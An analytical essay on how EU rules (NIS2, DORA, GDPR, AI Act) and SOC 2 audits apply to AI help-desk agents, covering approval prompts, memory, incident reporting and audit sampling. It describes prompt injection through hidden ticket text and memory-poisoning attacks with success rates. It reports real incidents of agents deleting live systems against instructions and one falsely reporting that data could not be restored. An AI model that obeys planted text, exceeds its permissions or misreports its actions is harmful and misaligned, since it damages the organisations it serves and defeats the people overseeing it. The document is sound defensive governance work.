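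*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it does not show how often approval prevented damage.

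Adding approval prompts can weaken security. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine approval and keeps clicking. The second reviewer checks more requests but is more likely to let a malicious one through. This argument rests on a model of tired reviewers, but it fits reports of people turning prompts off. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work without asking, cut prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

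The wording of the prompt matters as well. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie an approval to particular effects. With simulated approvers, every such design completed all 97 ordinary tasks, at an average of 0.75 prompts per task. Simulated approvers do not get tired, so the tests are weak evidence of how a real help-desk manager would respond. According to the paper, approval protects only the effects the approver is asked about. The account system should therefore write the approval prompt for the support agent's actions, such as "New password for the finance director, requested in a clerk's ticket." A manipulated agent that writes its own prompt may describe the reset as routine, much as agents in the competition hid what they had done.

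An agent may keep trying after a person refuses its request. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and was unsure whether it still respected the limit. If the manager refuses a reset, the provider's software should end the agent's access to that ticket.

To save people from reviewing an agent's requests, companies can use a second AI model to do it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that this was often the only alternative to asking the user, and that users may have little or no control over how the reviewer decides. These reviewers also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.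 The hostile ticket may also manipulate a reviewing model that reads it.

This evidence supports reserving approval for a few senior accounts, where a manager has time to phone.

### What each view can claim

People who think the existing rules suffice can point out that the best defence against a manipulated agent is least privilege, which NIS2's annex and the DORA standard already require for software. On a strict reading, a login that can reset any account for any ticket gives the agent more access than its task needs, so a provider hit by the white-text attack may already have broken the rules. But the task could also be read more loosely as "resetting staff accounts", which would allow such a login, and no authority appears to have ruled out that reading.

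The evidence best supports the case for added controls. It shows which details the general rules do not specify: permissions tied to the ticket, tests by attackers who adapt, a limit on repeated attempts, and required approval for only the most sensitive actions. A company could already write each of these into its ISO 27001 or SOC 2 controls, and an auditor could test them. However, most of the experiments measure how well models resist attacks. They provide much less evidence of how well a complete help desk with these limits would withstand attacks, or how much useful work it would refuse.

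Supporters of new law have a narrower case on access, because the provider and the bank already have binding duties there. Their stronger argument is that models differ in how well they resist attacks. The same attack failed in every attempt on some models but succeeded in 43% of attempts on another, and customers can see such differences only if somebody publishes comparable results. Developers choose which tests to report, and NIS2 and DORA affect most of them only through their customers' supplier checks. A duty to publish results from a common test would help the bank choose a model. It would help the chain of clothing shops even more, because its 30-person supplier may have no binding duty to limit what its agent can access.

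## Do change control and data rules reach an agent's memory?

Access rules limit which accounts the support agent can reach, but not how it handles a ticket within those limits. The agent may decide whether to phone an employee before a reset, and a note from an old ticket can change that decision. The notes are stored data, which the provider must protect and eventually delete, and they also act as settings that change the agent's behavior. Change control requires somebody to approve, test and record a change before it takes effect, but nobody files a change request when an agent saves a note.

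### A note from one customer's ticket

Suppose the provider runs the same agent, with one shared memory, for the bank and for an insurer. In March a bank employee, M. de Wit, writes that she cannot take the usual callback because she lost her voice after a throat operation. She asks for a new password to be sent to her private email address, and a technician who knows her agrees. The agent saves a note that staff who cannot speak may receive passwords at a private address, as M. de Wit did after her operation. In June an impostor writes to the help desk, posing as an employee of the insurer who has lost their voice. The agent finds the note, skips the callback and sends the password to the address in the ticket.

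The note contains a name and information about somebody's health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The provider handles the bank's staff data on the bank's instructions, which do not include using it to serve the insurer. If the provider reuses the data for its own purposes, the GDPR treats it as a controller, fully responsible for that use. If the agent mentions M. de Wit in a reply to the insurer, the reply also breaches the confidentiality of the bank's data, which NIS2 and DORA protect.

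The note acted as a setting, turning one technician's one-time exception into a rule for every customer. An engineer who wrote the same rule into the agent's instructions would have needed approval. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. The provider could delete the name and the operation from the note, satisfy the data rules, and still have an agent that skips callbacks.

### What Spain's data protection authority recommends

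The most detailed official advice on agent memory is in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published in February 2026. It distinguishes three kinds of long-term memory: facts, past events that serve as examples, and rules for doing a task, which some agents refine on their own. The March note fits all three categories.

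In the AEPD's customer service example, an agent may keep old cases to answer new ones better, but the organisation has to ask whether the agent needs past customers' personal data for that. If the memory is one undivided store, a customer could use prompt injection to extract information about other customers or staff.

The AEPD mainly recommends dividing the memory by purpose, case, user or a combination of these. A separate store for each customer would have kept the March note away from the insurer, but it would not have stopped an impostor at the bank. For security, a more important AEPD measure is to separate the memory that the IT department manages from the memory that builds up around users, and to exclude the user memory from certain actions, such as final decisions or the use of particular tools. The support agent could then remember that M. de Wit prefers to write in Dutch, while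 the software that decides on callbacks would never receive the note.

The AEPD also recommends strict deletion periods for each category of data and regular cleaning, including the removal of unused entries and stray passwords. It says organisations should be able to switch memory off for risky subtasks, and that telling an agent to ignore its memory is not equivalent. People must be able to see, correct and erase their data in the memory, and the AEPD extends this to the agent's logs, which often hold the same details. In its version of the rule of two, the AEPD counts changing long-term memory as an automatic action, like sending an email.

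The guidance lists possible measures without requiring any particular one, but the GDPR's duties to minimise, limit and erase personal data are binding. Those duties apply only to personal data. The agent's earlier note that the treasury team wants its shared mailbox unlocked without a callback may not name anyone, so an authority could have little basis to act on it until it led to a breach. ISO 27001 is broader, because control 8.10 requires an organisation to delete any information it no longer needs. SOC 2 has disposal criteria only in its optional confidentiality and privacy categories.

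### Whether a note, a tool or a new model is a change

The bank's change control rule is Article 17 of EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, the detailed standard under DORA. It applies to "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". The people who approve a change must be independent of those who request it or carry it out. The bank must also test the change, record its purpose and expected outcome, assess its effect on existing security measures, and have a way to abort or reverse it.

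The provider follows section 6.4 of the annex to the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. That section covers releases, modifications and emergency changes to software and hardware in operation, as well as configuration changes. The provider must document each change and, depending on its risk assessment, test it before it takes effect. ISO control 8.32 requires change management for information systems and the facilities that run them. SOC 2's criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures.

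The table applies these rules to three events. The answers are interpretations, since none of the texts mentions agents.

| Event | DORA standard, Article 17 | NIS2 annex, section 6.4 | ISO control 8.32 | SOC 2, CC8.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a note | Only if the note alters a system or a security parameter | Only if the note counts as configuration | Unclear | Possibly, because the criterion covers data |
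| An engineer adds a tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer updates the model | Yes, as a software change | Probably, and section 5.1.7 covers suppliers' changes | Yes, together with control 5.22 on suppliers | Depends on the controls the company lists |

Change control is easy to apply to a new tool, as long as a person adds it. An agent that finds a tool in an online registry and starts using it changes the system just as much, but without anyone's approval. The provider can prevent this by letting the agent call only tools on a fixed list.

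Model updates are clearly changes, but the bank and the provider can only test updates they know about. BaFin classes the model as a software asset, so on its reading of DORA a new version falls under Article 17. The NIS2 annex requires the provider to analyse the risks of changes to its suppliers' products and services, but the terms it lists for supplier contracts, which cover incidents, audits and subcontracting, include no duty to announce changes. The AEPD recommends that organisations keep the power to decide when an update goes live and be able to return to the old version. The provider can often do this by choosing a dated model version, which large developers commonly sell and keep fixed until they retire it.

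It is hard to decide whether an agent's saved notes count as changes. If every note were a change under Article 17, the agent would be requesting, approving and carrying out its own changes, which the rule on independence forbids. To comply, an agent that handled 200 tickets a day and saved a note for one in ten would need someone independent to review 20 notes a day, and that person would probably soon stop reading them. CC8.1 covers changes to data, but accountants are unlikely to read that literally, because it would then include every ticket an employee submits.

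A more workable reading treats the memory feature as the change. The provider would approve it once, with limits on what the agent may store and what the notes may affect. IT departments similarly approve routine, low-risk changes by type in advance. The approval would cover a note about a broken printer, but a person would review a note about skipping an identity check.

Section 6.3 of the NIS2 annex, on configuration, could also apply. It requires the provider to lay down secure configurations and have tools that enforce them for as long as a system is in operation. If the callback is part of the laid-down configuration, the provider has to notice when the agent stops making callbacks, whether or not the note itself was a change. This is the best argument that the existing text suffices for memory, but it depends on the provider having written the callback rule down as configuration. A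 provider that left the rule in the agent's instructions could say there was no setting to enforce. The Commission could close that gap by adding a sentence to section 6.4 stating that stored notes that affect security steps count as configuration.

### The comparison with product law

EU product law does not bind the provider here, but it is a useful comparison because it has long addressed when altered software becomes a different product. The AI Act's rules on modification matter for high-risk systems, such as an agent that ranks job applications.

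Article 3(23) of the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after a system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the legal requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

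The idea comes from older product law, which the Commission explains in its non-binding Blue Guide. According to Nannini and colleagues, the guide treats a software change as a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- it alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate;
- it changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk;
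- somebody makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. Suppose the recruitment agent saves a note that a manager rejected two applicants with career breaks, and then ranks such applicants lower. The note changes the agent's performance and increases the risk of discrimination. But nobody has supplied the product again, so the third condition is probably not met. It is also unclear who made the modification, because the manager only rejected two applicants and the agent drew the conclusion. The Act's own definition fits better because it doesn't require a new supply.

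Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change in an agent. Behaviour the provider anticipated, such as choosing among documented tools or retrieving documents, is not a substantial modification if the provider tested it and included it in the assessment. Continuous learning, in which new data changes the model's weights, may be a substantial modification. Emergent drift, which includes unexpected ways of using tools and memory that gradually shifts what the agent does, is the hardest to classify.

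Document lookup and behavioral drift through memory are harder to tell apart than they seem, because the software often works the same way in both cases. It searches a store of text and gives the model the relevant passages. The difference is that the agent writes its own notes as it works, whereas staff can review a library of company policies before the agent uses it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a general-purpose AI model counts as its provider if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Saving a note to an agent's memory involves no training, so it could completely change the agent's conduct without coming near that threshold.

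Because of these difficulties, Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider that cannot trace a high-risk agent's drift cannot lawfully sell the agent in the EU today. They argue that a provider cannot meet the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale if it cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as it did at the assessment.

Those requirements do not apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirmed the delay to December 2027 for most of the high-risk purposes the Act lists, including recruitment, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The delay does not refute the argument about what the Act requires, but that argument can be disputed on other grounds. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in its assessment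 are not substantial modifications. A provider could use this to define what its agent may remember and how far its behaviour may change. The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, not identical behaviour.

The conclusion is therefore sound but narrow. It applies only to agents whose drift can't be traced, and a provider can avoid such drift by restricting the agent's memory or turning it off. The conclusion would be stronger if there were no reliable way to measure drift, and Nannini and colleagues say that validated methods for evaluating agents are nearly absent. The European Commission's *Article 96* page, which reproduces the Act as amended by July 2026, confirms that the Commission must write guidelines on substantial modification. Those guidelines could settle whether changes in an agent's memory count as substantial modification.

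### How attackers plant a memory

An attacker can plant the note. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which hidden text in a document leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The attacker cannot see the memory and takes no part in later conversations. The attack works only if the system stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

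The researchers paired 700 false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts and Kimi K2.6 in 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories meant to affect its use of tools. To test the later stages, the researchers started new sessions without the document, some in a simulated environment where the assistant could use tools. When the system retrieved a false memory in that environment, the assistant did what the attacker wanted in 60–89% of cases, depending on the model.

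The full attack succeeded less often because each stage can fail. Where a separate program managed the memory, the attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41–74% of cases. It led to the attacker's intended action in up to 66% of cases where the later task was close to the attacker's goal. Such tasks are common at a help desk because many tickets are similar, so an attacker who plants a false note about password resets can expect the agent to look it up soon.

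*MemPoison* (2026) reports similar results for ten agents without defences. With clean memories, they completed 91–97% of tasks correctly. With poisoned memories, they gave the attacker's chosen answer in 55–67% of cases. A provider that tests its agent before release only with an empty or clean memory would therefore get good results and miss this risk. Poisoned notes that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than notes from users' own messages, so checking only what people type would miss the more damaging route.

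Some earlier figures need more caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that a well-known attack, which planted memories in over 95% of attempts and usually achieved its goal in over 70%, was tested largely under idealised conditions. Pulipaka and colleagues also used simulated tasks, and their results vary too much between models for one rate to describe agents in general.

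According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), defences against ordinary prompt injection only partly protect memory, and agents that store and retrieve notes freely do better on long tasks but are easier to poison. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences led agents to store fewer false memories but failed on other models or against attackers who adapted. When a separate program writes the memories after a conversation ends, a check on the conversation comes too early to catch them.

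There is less evidence on drift without an attacker. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath, who proposes an Agent Stability Index and describes drift in meaning, in coordination between agents and in behaviour. Rath found that the decline is measurable but not linear, so a few stable weeks are a poor guide to the next one.

### Snapshots, thresholds and reassessment

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save versions of the agent's tool list, memory and policies at set intervals. Providers would also compare the agent's behaviour with the behaviour they originally assessed, with an automatic alarm when the difference passes a threshold. They would then follow a written procedure to decide whether the change is large enough to need a new assessment.

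For the support agent, the snapshots would be the most useful part. After the June reset, the provider could compare the memory with earlier versions to find when the note appeared. If each note also recorded the ticket it came from, the provider could delete everything a hostile sender had planted and keep the rest. Restoring an old snapshot would remove months of useful notes as well. Neither deleting the planted notes nor restoring a snapshot would undo the resets the agent had already made.

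A threshold on skipped callbacks can detect a broad drift in the agent's behavior but miss a rare attack. Suppose the agent handles 200 resets a day and normally skips the callback in 2% of them, for approved reasons. That is four a day, with a standard deviation of about two. An alarm set at ten a day would go off by chance on about two working days a year. If drift raised the rate to 6%, or twelve a day, the alarm would go off on most days. But a planted note that let one impostor through each week would add only one skipped callback a week, too small a change for the alarm to detect.

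Targeted notes need a different kind of test. The AEPD recommends keeping a fixed set of test cases with known correct results, and the provider could run such tickets every night against a copy of the agent with its current memory. A lost-voice ticket in the set would have exposed the March note before June. But the test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, so it would miss a note that takes effect only when a ticket mentions a particular project, unless the set contained a ticket mentioning that project. It is safer to leave the callback to ordinary software that no note can switch off.

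Snapshots also conflict with the data rules. If M. de Wit asks for erasure in May, copies of the March memory still contain her operation. The provider can keep snapshots for a short, fixed period, or store personal details apart from the notes so that deleting them once removes them everywhere. Replaying a snapshot is also a problem for the bank, because Article 16 of the DORA standard allows only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data in test environments. Exceptions need approval and are allowed only for specific tests and limited periods. A replay may also be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model version the agent used at the time.

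Much of the proposal already has some basis in the rules. Article 17 of the DORA standard requires a way to recover from a failed change, and the NIS2 annex requires the provider to review its logs for unusual trends and set alarm thresholds "where appropriate". None of the four frameworks specifies what to measure, how often to save the memory or how far an agent may drift before somebody has to reassess it. The provider has to make those choices itself, and one that sets its alarm at 30 skipped callbacks a day would have a threshold but almost no protection.

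## Do agent failures count as reportable incidents?

When an alarm goes off, the provider and the bank have to find out what happened and decide whether they must report it to an authority. NIS2 and DORA both require reports of serious incidents. Neither law's definition of an incident mentions an attacker, but some of the reporting thresholds do, so two failures that cause the same damage can create different reporting duties depending on whether an attacker was involved.

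### What the definitions cover

The European Union's NIS2 directive defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or services that run on network and information systems. DORA's definition covers an event or series of linked events "unplanned by the financial entity" that compromises the security of its systems and harms its data or services (Springlex, 2022).

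An agent's mistaken deletion of a bank's records is "unplanned" even though the bank deliberately gave the agent the right to delete records, because the bank didn't plan that particular deletion. Similarly, a bank that gives technicians administrator rights doesn't plan for them to wipe a server. The deletion also compromises security even though the agent was authorised, because security in both laws means resisting such events whatever their cause, and the bank's system failed to do so. BaFin also reads the duty this way, and lists model errors, data loss and performance problems among the AI-related incidents that firms should be able to recognise.

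The bank must record every such incident under Article 17 of DORA but has to report only "major" ones. NIS2 requires reports only of "significant" incidents. If the reset tool refuses a request prompted by hidden text, and nothing else happens, NIS2 classes the event as a near miss, which a company may report voluntarily.

### Which thresholds need an attacker

Under Article 23 of NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the company's services or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. The incident doesn't have to involve an attacker, so a hospital whose own agent wiped its appointment lists would apply this test, along with any requirements its national law adds.

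Managed service providers have a more exact test because Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 lists the cases that count as reportable for them. The European Commission intended the list to be exhaustive, although member states can go further. The bank's thresholds are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). The table leaves out a few grounds that are unlikely to apply to a help desk, such as a death.

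| Ground | Provider: significant if | Bank: threshold met if | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | A "suspectedly malicious action" compromises the service's data, however few people it affects | "Successful, malicious and unauthorised access" may lead to data losses | Yes |
| Data loss without an attack | It affects more than 5% of the service's EU users, or more than 1 million if that is fewer | It harms the bank's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | No |
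| Outage | The service is down for over 30 minutes, or limited for over an hour for the same share of users | A service that supports a critical function is down for over 2 hours, or the incident lasts over 24 hours | No |
| Money | Direct loss could exceed €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower | Costs and losses exceed €100,000, or probably will | No |
| Clients and reputation | No separate ground | It affects over 10% of the service's clients or over 100,000 of them, or draws press coverage or repeated complaints | No |

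Any one of these grounds is enough for the provider. For the bank, the incident must first have affected critical services, including systems that support critical or important functions. It is then major if it involved malicious access that may lead to data losses, or if it meets two of the other thresholds.

### A hidden instruction that discloses records

Suppose a ticket contains an instruction in white text to send the account records of 40 bank employees to an outside address, and the support agent follows it. The records list the phone number each employee uses to receive login codes and the systems they can access.

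The provider must report this loss even though the agent used a valid login and nobody broke in, because the rule that applies to the provider depends on the action that caused the loss. Disclosure of a single record would have been enough to require a report.

The bank's position is less clear because its rule depends on access. On a narrow reading, only the agent entered the account system, with permission, and the attacker received an email. On a wider reading, the attacker used the agent to get in. The recitals of Regulation 2024/1772 support the wider reading, since they are meant to cover unauthorised intrusions that may lead to data leaks. On that reading, the incident would be major without any further test.

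On the narrow reading, the incident would need to meet two other thresholds. The account system controls who can enter the payment systems, so the leak probably affected critical services. The loss of confidentiality could meet the data threshold if it harms the bank's ability to meet its regulatory duties. Slow detection may bring the incident over the duration threshold, because the bank must count from when the incident occurred if it can establish that. A leak on Monday that the bank discovers on Thursday has already lasted more than 24 hours. The bank would probably have to report on either reading, but no supervisor appears to have said whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access.

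The GDPR also requires the bank to report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The provider, which handles the staff data for the bank, must tell the bank about the breach without undue delay.

### A deletion with no attacker

In the other case, a technician asks the agent to remove the accounts of former staff. The agent picks the wrong list and deletes the accounts of 600 current branch employees, and the provider restores them from a backup three hours later.

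If the provider's help-desk service has 40,000 users in the EU, the 5% threshold is 2,000 people, and 600 is well below it. The provider could also argue that the threshold doesn't apply, because its rule on data covers integrity, confidentiality and authenticity but not availability. On this argument, a deletion it reversed from a backup was only a loss of availability. That is weak, since a staff list missing 600 names is also inaccurate, which is a loss of integrity.

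The incident could still be significant because of its financial cost. For a provider with an annual turnover of €8 million, the threshold is a loss of €400,000, including overtime, contractual penalties and compensation to the bank. Three hours of lost logins would probably cost less than that, so the provider would not have to report the incident under NIS2. If hidden text had caused the same deletion and the deletion had compromised the data's integrity, the provider would have had to report it even if only one employee had lost an account.

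The bank probably does have to report the accident. Branch staff could not enter systems that support payments, and the downtime exceeded the two-hour threshold, which also covers partial outages for internal users. The bank needs to meet only one more threshold, such as repeated complaints from different clients or costs above €100,000. Its final report must explain the root cause, and most of the evidence is in the logs of a provider that has no reporting duty of its own. The bank's contract should therefore require the provider to hand over its logs quickly.

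Small failures can also add up to a reportable incident. Under both regimes, incidents that happen at least twice within six months and have the same apparent root cause can count as one. The provider's incidents must together exceed the financial limit, while the bank's must together meet the test for a major incident, and the bank has to check for this every month. An agent is likely to repeat a mistake because the note or instruction that caused it stays in place. A bank can see the connection between a dozen lockouts if it records each as "agent chose the wrong account" rather than as an unclear ticket.

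### When the reports are due

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets DORA's current deadlines. The bank must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report.

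Once a company becomes aware of a significant incident, NIS2 requires it to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within a month of the notification.

The timeline assumes that both companies learn of the 40 disclosed records at 09:00 on Thursday 5 November 2026, that the bank classifies the incident as major at 15:00, and that both file as late as the rules allow.

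| Deadline | Provider, under NIS2 | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 5 November, 19:00 | | Initial notification (DORA) |
| Friday 6 November, 09:00 | Early warning | |
| Sunday 8 November, 09:00 | Incident notification | Report to the data protection authority (GDPR) |
| Sunday 8 November, 19:00 | | Intermediate report (DORA) |
| Tuesday 8 December | Final report | Final report (DORA) |

When a DORA deadline falls on a weekend, smaller financial firms may wait until noon on the next working day to report, but banks may do so only for the final report.

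### Where unclear logs cost time

The provider's NIS2 deadlines start when, after an initial assessment, it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. Suppose the agent used the login of the branch manager, A. Visser, so the log shows Visser sending out the 40 records. Investigators will probably interview Visser and check for a stolen password before they look at the agent. That may take a day or more, but it should not delay the early warning much, because a leak by a dishonest manager or through a stolen password would also be a suspectedly malicious action.

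The deletion is harder to classify. If the log shows only that a shared account removed 600 users, the cause could be a technician's slip, a mistake by the agent, hidden text or sabotage. On the numbers above, the provider has to report the deletion only if the cause was hidden text or sabotage. The best evidence is the text the agent had read, if the provider kept it. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey suggests that many companies would face this problem.

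A cautious provider would send the early warning anyway. The rule requires only suspicion, the warning can be short, and under NIS2 notifying does not by itself increase the company's liability.

Unclear logs can even give the bank more time to report. A bank that has not classified an incident as major within 24 hours has four hours to report it from whenever it does. The rule sets no deadline for classification, and a bank that can't tell what its agent did has a plausible reason for taking longer. A supervisor could still criticise a slow classification, since DORA requires firms to have procedures for classifying incidents.

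### Three incidents from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, a coding agent from the American company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, and the agent wrongly reported that it could not restore them. Lemkin described the deletion on social media, where Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones. Neither Lemkin nor Replit is known to have reported it to an authority.

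Even if NIS2 had applied, it would probably not have required Replit to report the failure. Cloud providers have almost the same thresholds as managed service providers, and a mistake that affects one customer falls far short of the 5% of users threshold. If Lemkin's company had been an EU bank and the database had supported payments, DORA could well have required a report.

The other accident happened at Amazon in December 2025. The public learned of it from the *Financial Times*, which reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and the agent had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. A tool that shows customers their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. Amazon blamed an employee's access settings, not the AI.

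Few EU customers would have noticed the outage, so NIS2 would hardly have applied. If it had happened in Frankfurt, Amazon's argument about who was to blame would not have affected its duty to report, because the complete unavailability of a cloud service for more than 30 minutes is a significant incident whatever the cause. Amazon could have replied that the spending tool is only one feature of a larger service, but it would still have had to report the outage if it limited that service for more than 5% of its EU users for over an hour.

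In the third case, which Google disclosed publicly in September 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. If one of them was a managed service provider, it would probably have had to report any compromised data, because from its side the entry looked like an attack. For a bank, the answer could depend on when it learned that a misdirected test was responsible, since DORA's rule refers to malicious access without the word "suspectedly". A bank that already knew this could argue that nobody had acted maliciously.

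Google itself would probably not have had to report the incident under NIS2, because the duty covers incidents with a significant impact on a company's own services, and Google's were unaffected. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it defines these mainly in terms of harm to people, property, fundamental rights and critical infrastructure, so an intrusion that did little damage may not qualify. A company whose agent harms outsiders can therefore have a weaker duty to report than the companies harmed.

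### Labels and a single entry point

Even when a company reports an incident, the authority may not learn that an agent was involved. Regulation 2025/301 requires reports to include the type of incident, the attacker's techniques and the root causes, among other details, but not whether an AI system was involved. The European Union's DORA regulation requires the European Supervisory Authorities to publish yearly figures on major incidents, but figures based on these reports would not show how many involved agents.

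BaFin's non-binding guidance recommends that firms label AI-related incidents in their own records, agree with cloud providers on how to report incidents in AI systems, and analyse the causes in detail afterwards. Labels would help a bank most with its monthly check for recurring incidents, because it could find all of an agent's failures at once. They would be more useful to supervisors if the reporting form had a matching field.

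A company may currently have to report the same incident under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed a single entry point that would pass one report to every authority entitled to it. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sums up the principle as "report once, share many".

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections to a single entry point in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), dated 5 March. According to comments collected in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), the six consider a single entry point inadequate because it leaves the differences between the reporting rules in place. They would prefer an information point for companies and harmonised notification rules.

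EU member states agreed a common position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It includes a new approach to reporting cybersecurity and data incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council now has to negotiate the final text with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until the law takes effect, the separate reports remain due.

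For the support agent, the six governments have the better argument. With a single entry point, the bank would not have to report the same leak to two authorities, but the provider, a separate company, would still file its own report. Harmonised rules could also settle whether an agent following hidden text counts as "access", "action" or both.

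## Can an audit show that an agent was under control?

Incident reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed. For evidence about the rest of the support agent's work, the bank depends largely on the provider's auditors, who check a small sample of it. Auditors developed their methods for checking employees, who make mistakes often enough for a small sample to find some. An agent can do the same task 200 times a day and make a serious mistake once in ten weeks, which a small sample would probably miss.

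### Whether a control could work and whether it did

A control is well designed if it would prevent the problem, or catch it in time, whenever people and systems follow it. It operated effectively if they followed it throughout the period under examination. Among SOC 2 reports, only Type 2 covers operation as well as design.

Suppose the provider's rule is that a technician phones the employee before resetting a senior account. The rule is well designed, but to find out whether it worked from January to June, the accountants take the full list of senior resets, pick some at random and ask for proof of each call, such as a phone record. If 2 of 25 sampled resets have no proof, the report lists them as exceptions, and the accountants decide whether they are serious enough to require a qualified opinion.

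Suppose the agent handles these resets, and only its written instructions tell it to arrange the call. An accountant who understands prompt injection could reject that design without taking a sample, because text in a ticket can lead a model to ignore its instructions. An accountant unfamiliar with prompt injection might accept the instructions as a control and start sampling. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, the outline of a webcast for companies and auditors, lists the audit team's competence among the things to consider when a company uses AI.

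### What a sample of 25 can find

Professional standards leave the sample size to the auditor's judgement. For a control that runs many times a day, auditors commonly test 25 items, and some firms test 40 or 60. If *p* is the share of actions that break the rule, the formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a random sample of *n* actions includes at least one violation.

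| Actions that break the rule | Chance that a sample of 25 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 72% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | About 30,000 |

A sample of 25 is usually enough to catch a technician who skips one call in ten. If an agent breaks policy once in 10,000 actions, 399 out of 400 such samples would contain no violations. The support agent carries out only about 25,000 resets in six months, so the accountants would have to check every one, and they could expect to find two or three violations. That agent would be 99.99% reliable, which is within the range that the Princeton researchers proposed to NIST for critical infrastructure. A clean sample of 25 cannot show whether an agent is that reliable or breaks policy a hundred times as often.

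Changes to the agent during the year weaken the sample further. If the provider moved the agent to a new model twice, a sample of 25 items spread evenly over the year includes about eight from each version. The sample has a 93% chance of catching a fault that affects one action in ten all year, but a 57% chance if the fault occurs under only one version.

These figures also assume that the accountant recognises a violation. The reset that followed the white text in the clerk's email has a ticket, a valid login and a requester's name, so it would pass a check that every reset has a ticket. It would fail only a check that the account being reset belongs to the person who sent the email.

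### Testing the limit instead of the actions

Auditors usually treat ordinary software differently from people. A payroll program that calculates a deduction correctly once will do so every time until somebody changes it, so many auditors test an automated control once and then check the change records for the rest of the period. The agent is also software, but one correct reset is weak evidence that the next will be correct, because the agent may handle an identical ticket differently.

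The single test does work for the software around the model. Suppose the reset tool accepts only the account of the employee whose ticket is open. The accountants could then:

1. use the agent's login to request a reset of somebody else's account, and confirm that the tool refuses;
2. read the tool's settings and change records for the whole period, to see whether anybody relaxed or bypassed the rule;
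3. compare the account system's own count of resets with the agent's log, since a difference means that some resets left no entry;
4. run a script that compares the account with the ticket for every reset in the log.

Together these steps cover all 25,000 resets. Auditors call the last step population testing. Forvis Mazars' *AI in SOC Examinations* (2026) describes population testing and automatic collection of evidence from a client's systems as ways to reduce the burden on clients and make the evidence more reliable. The firm still wants human judgement to be central to every audit opinion.

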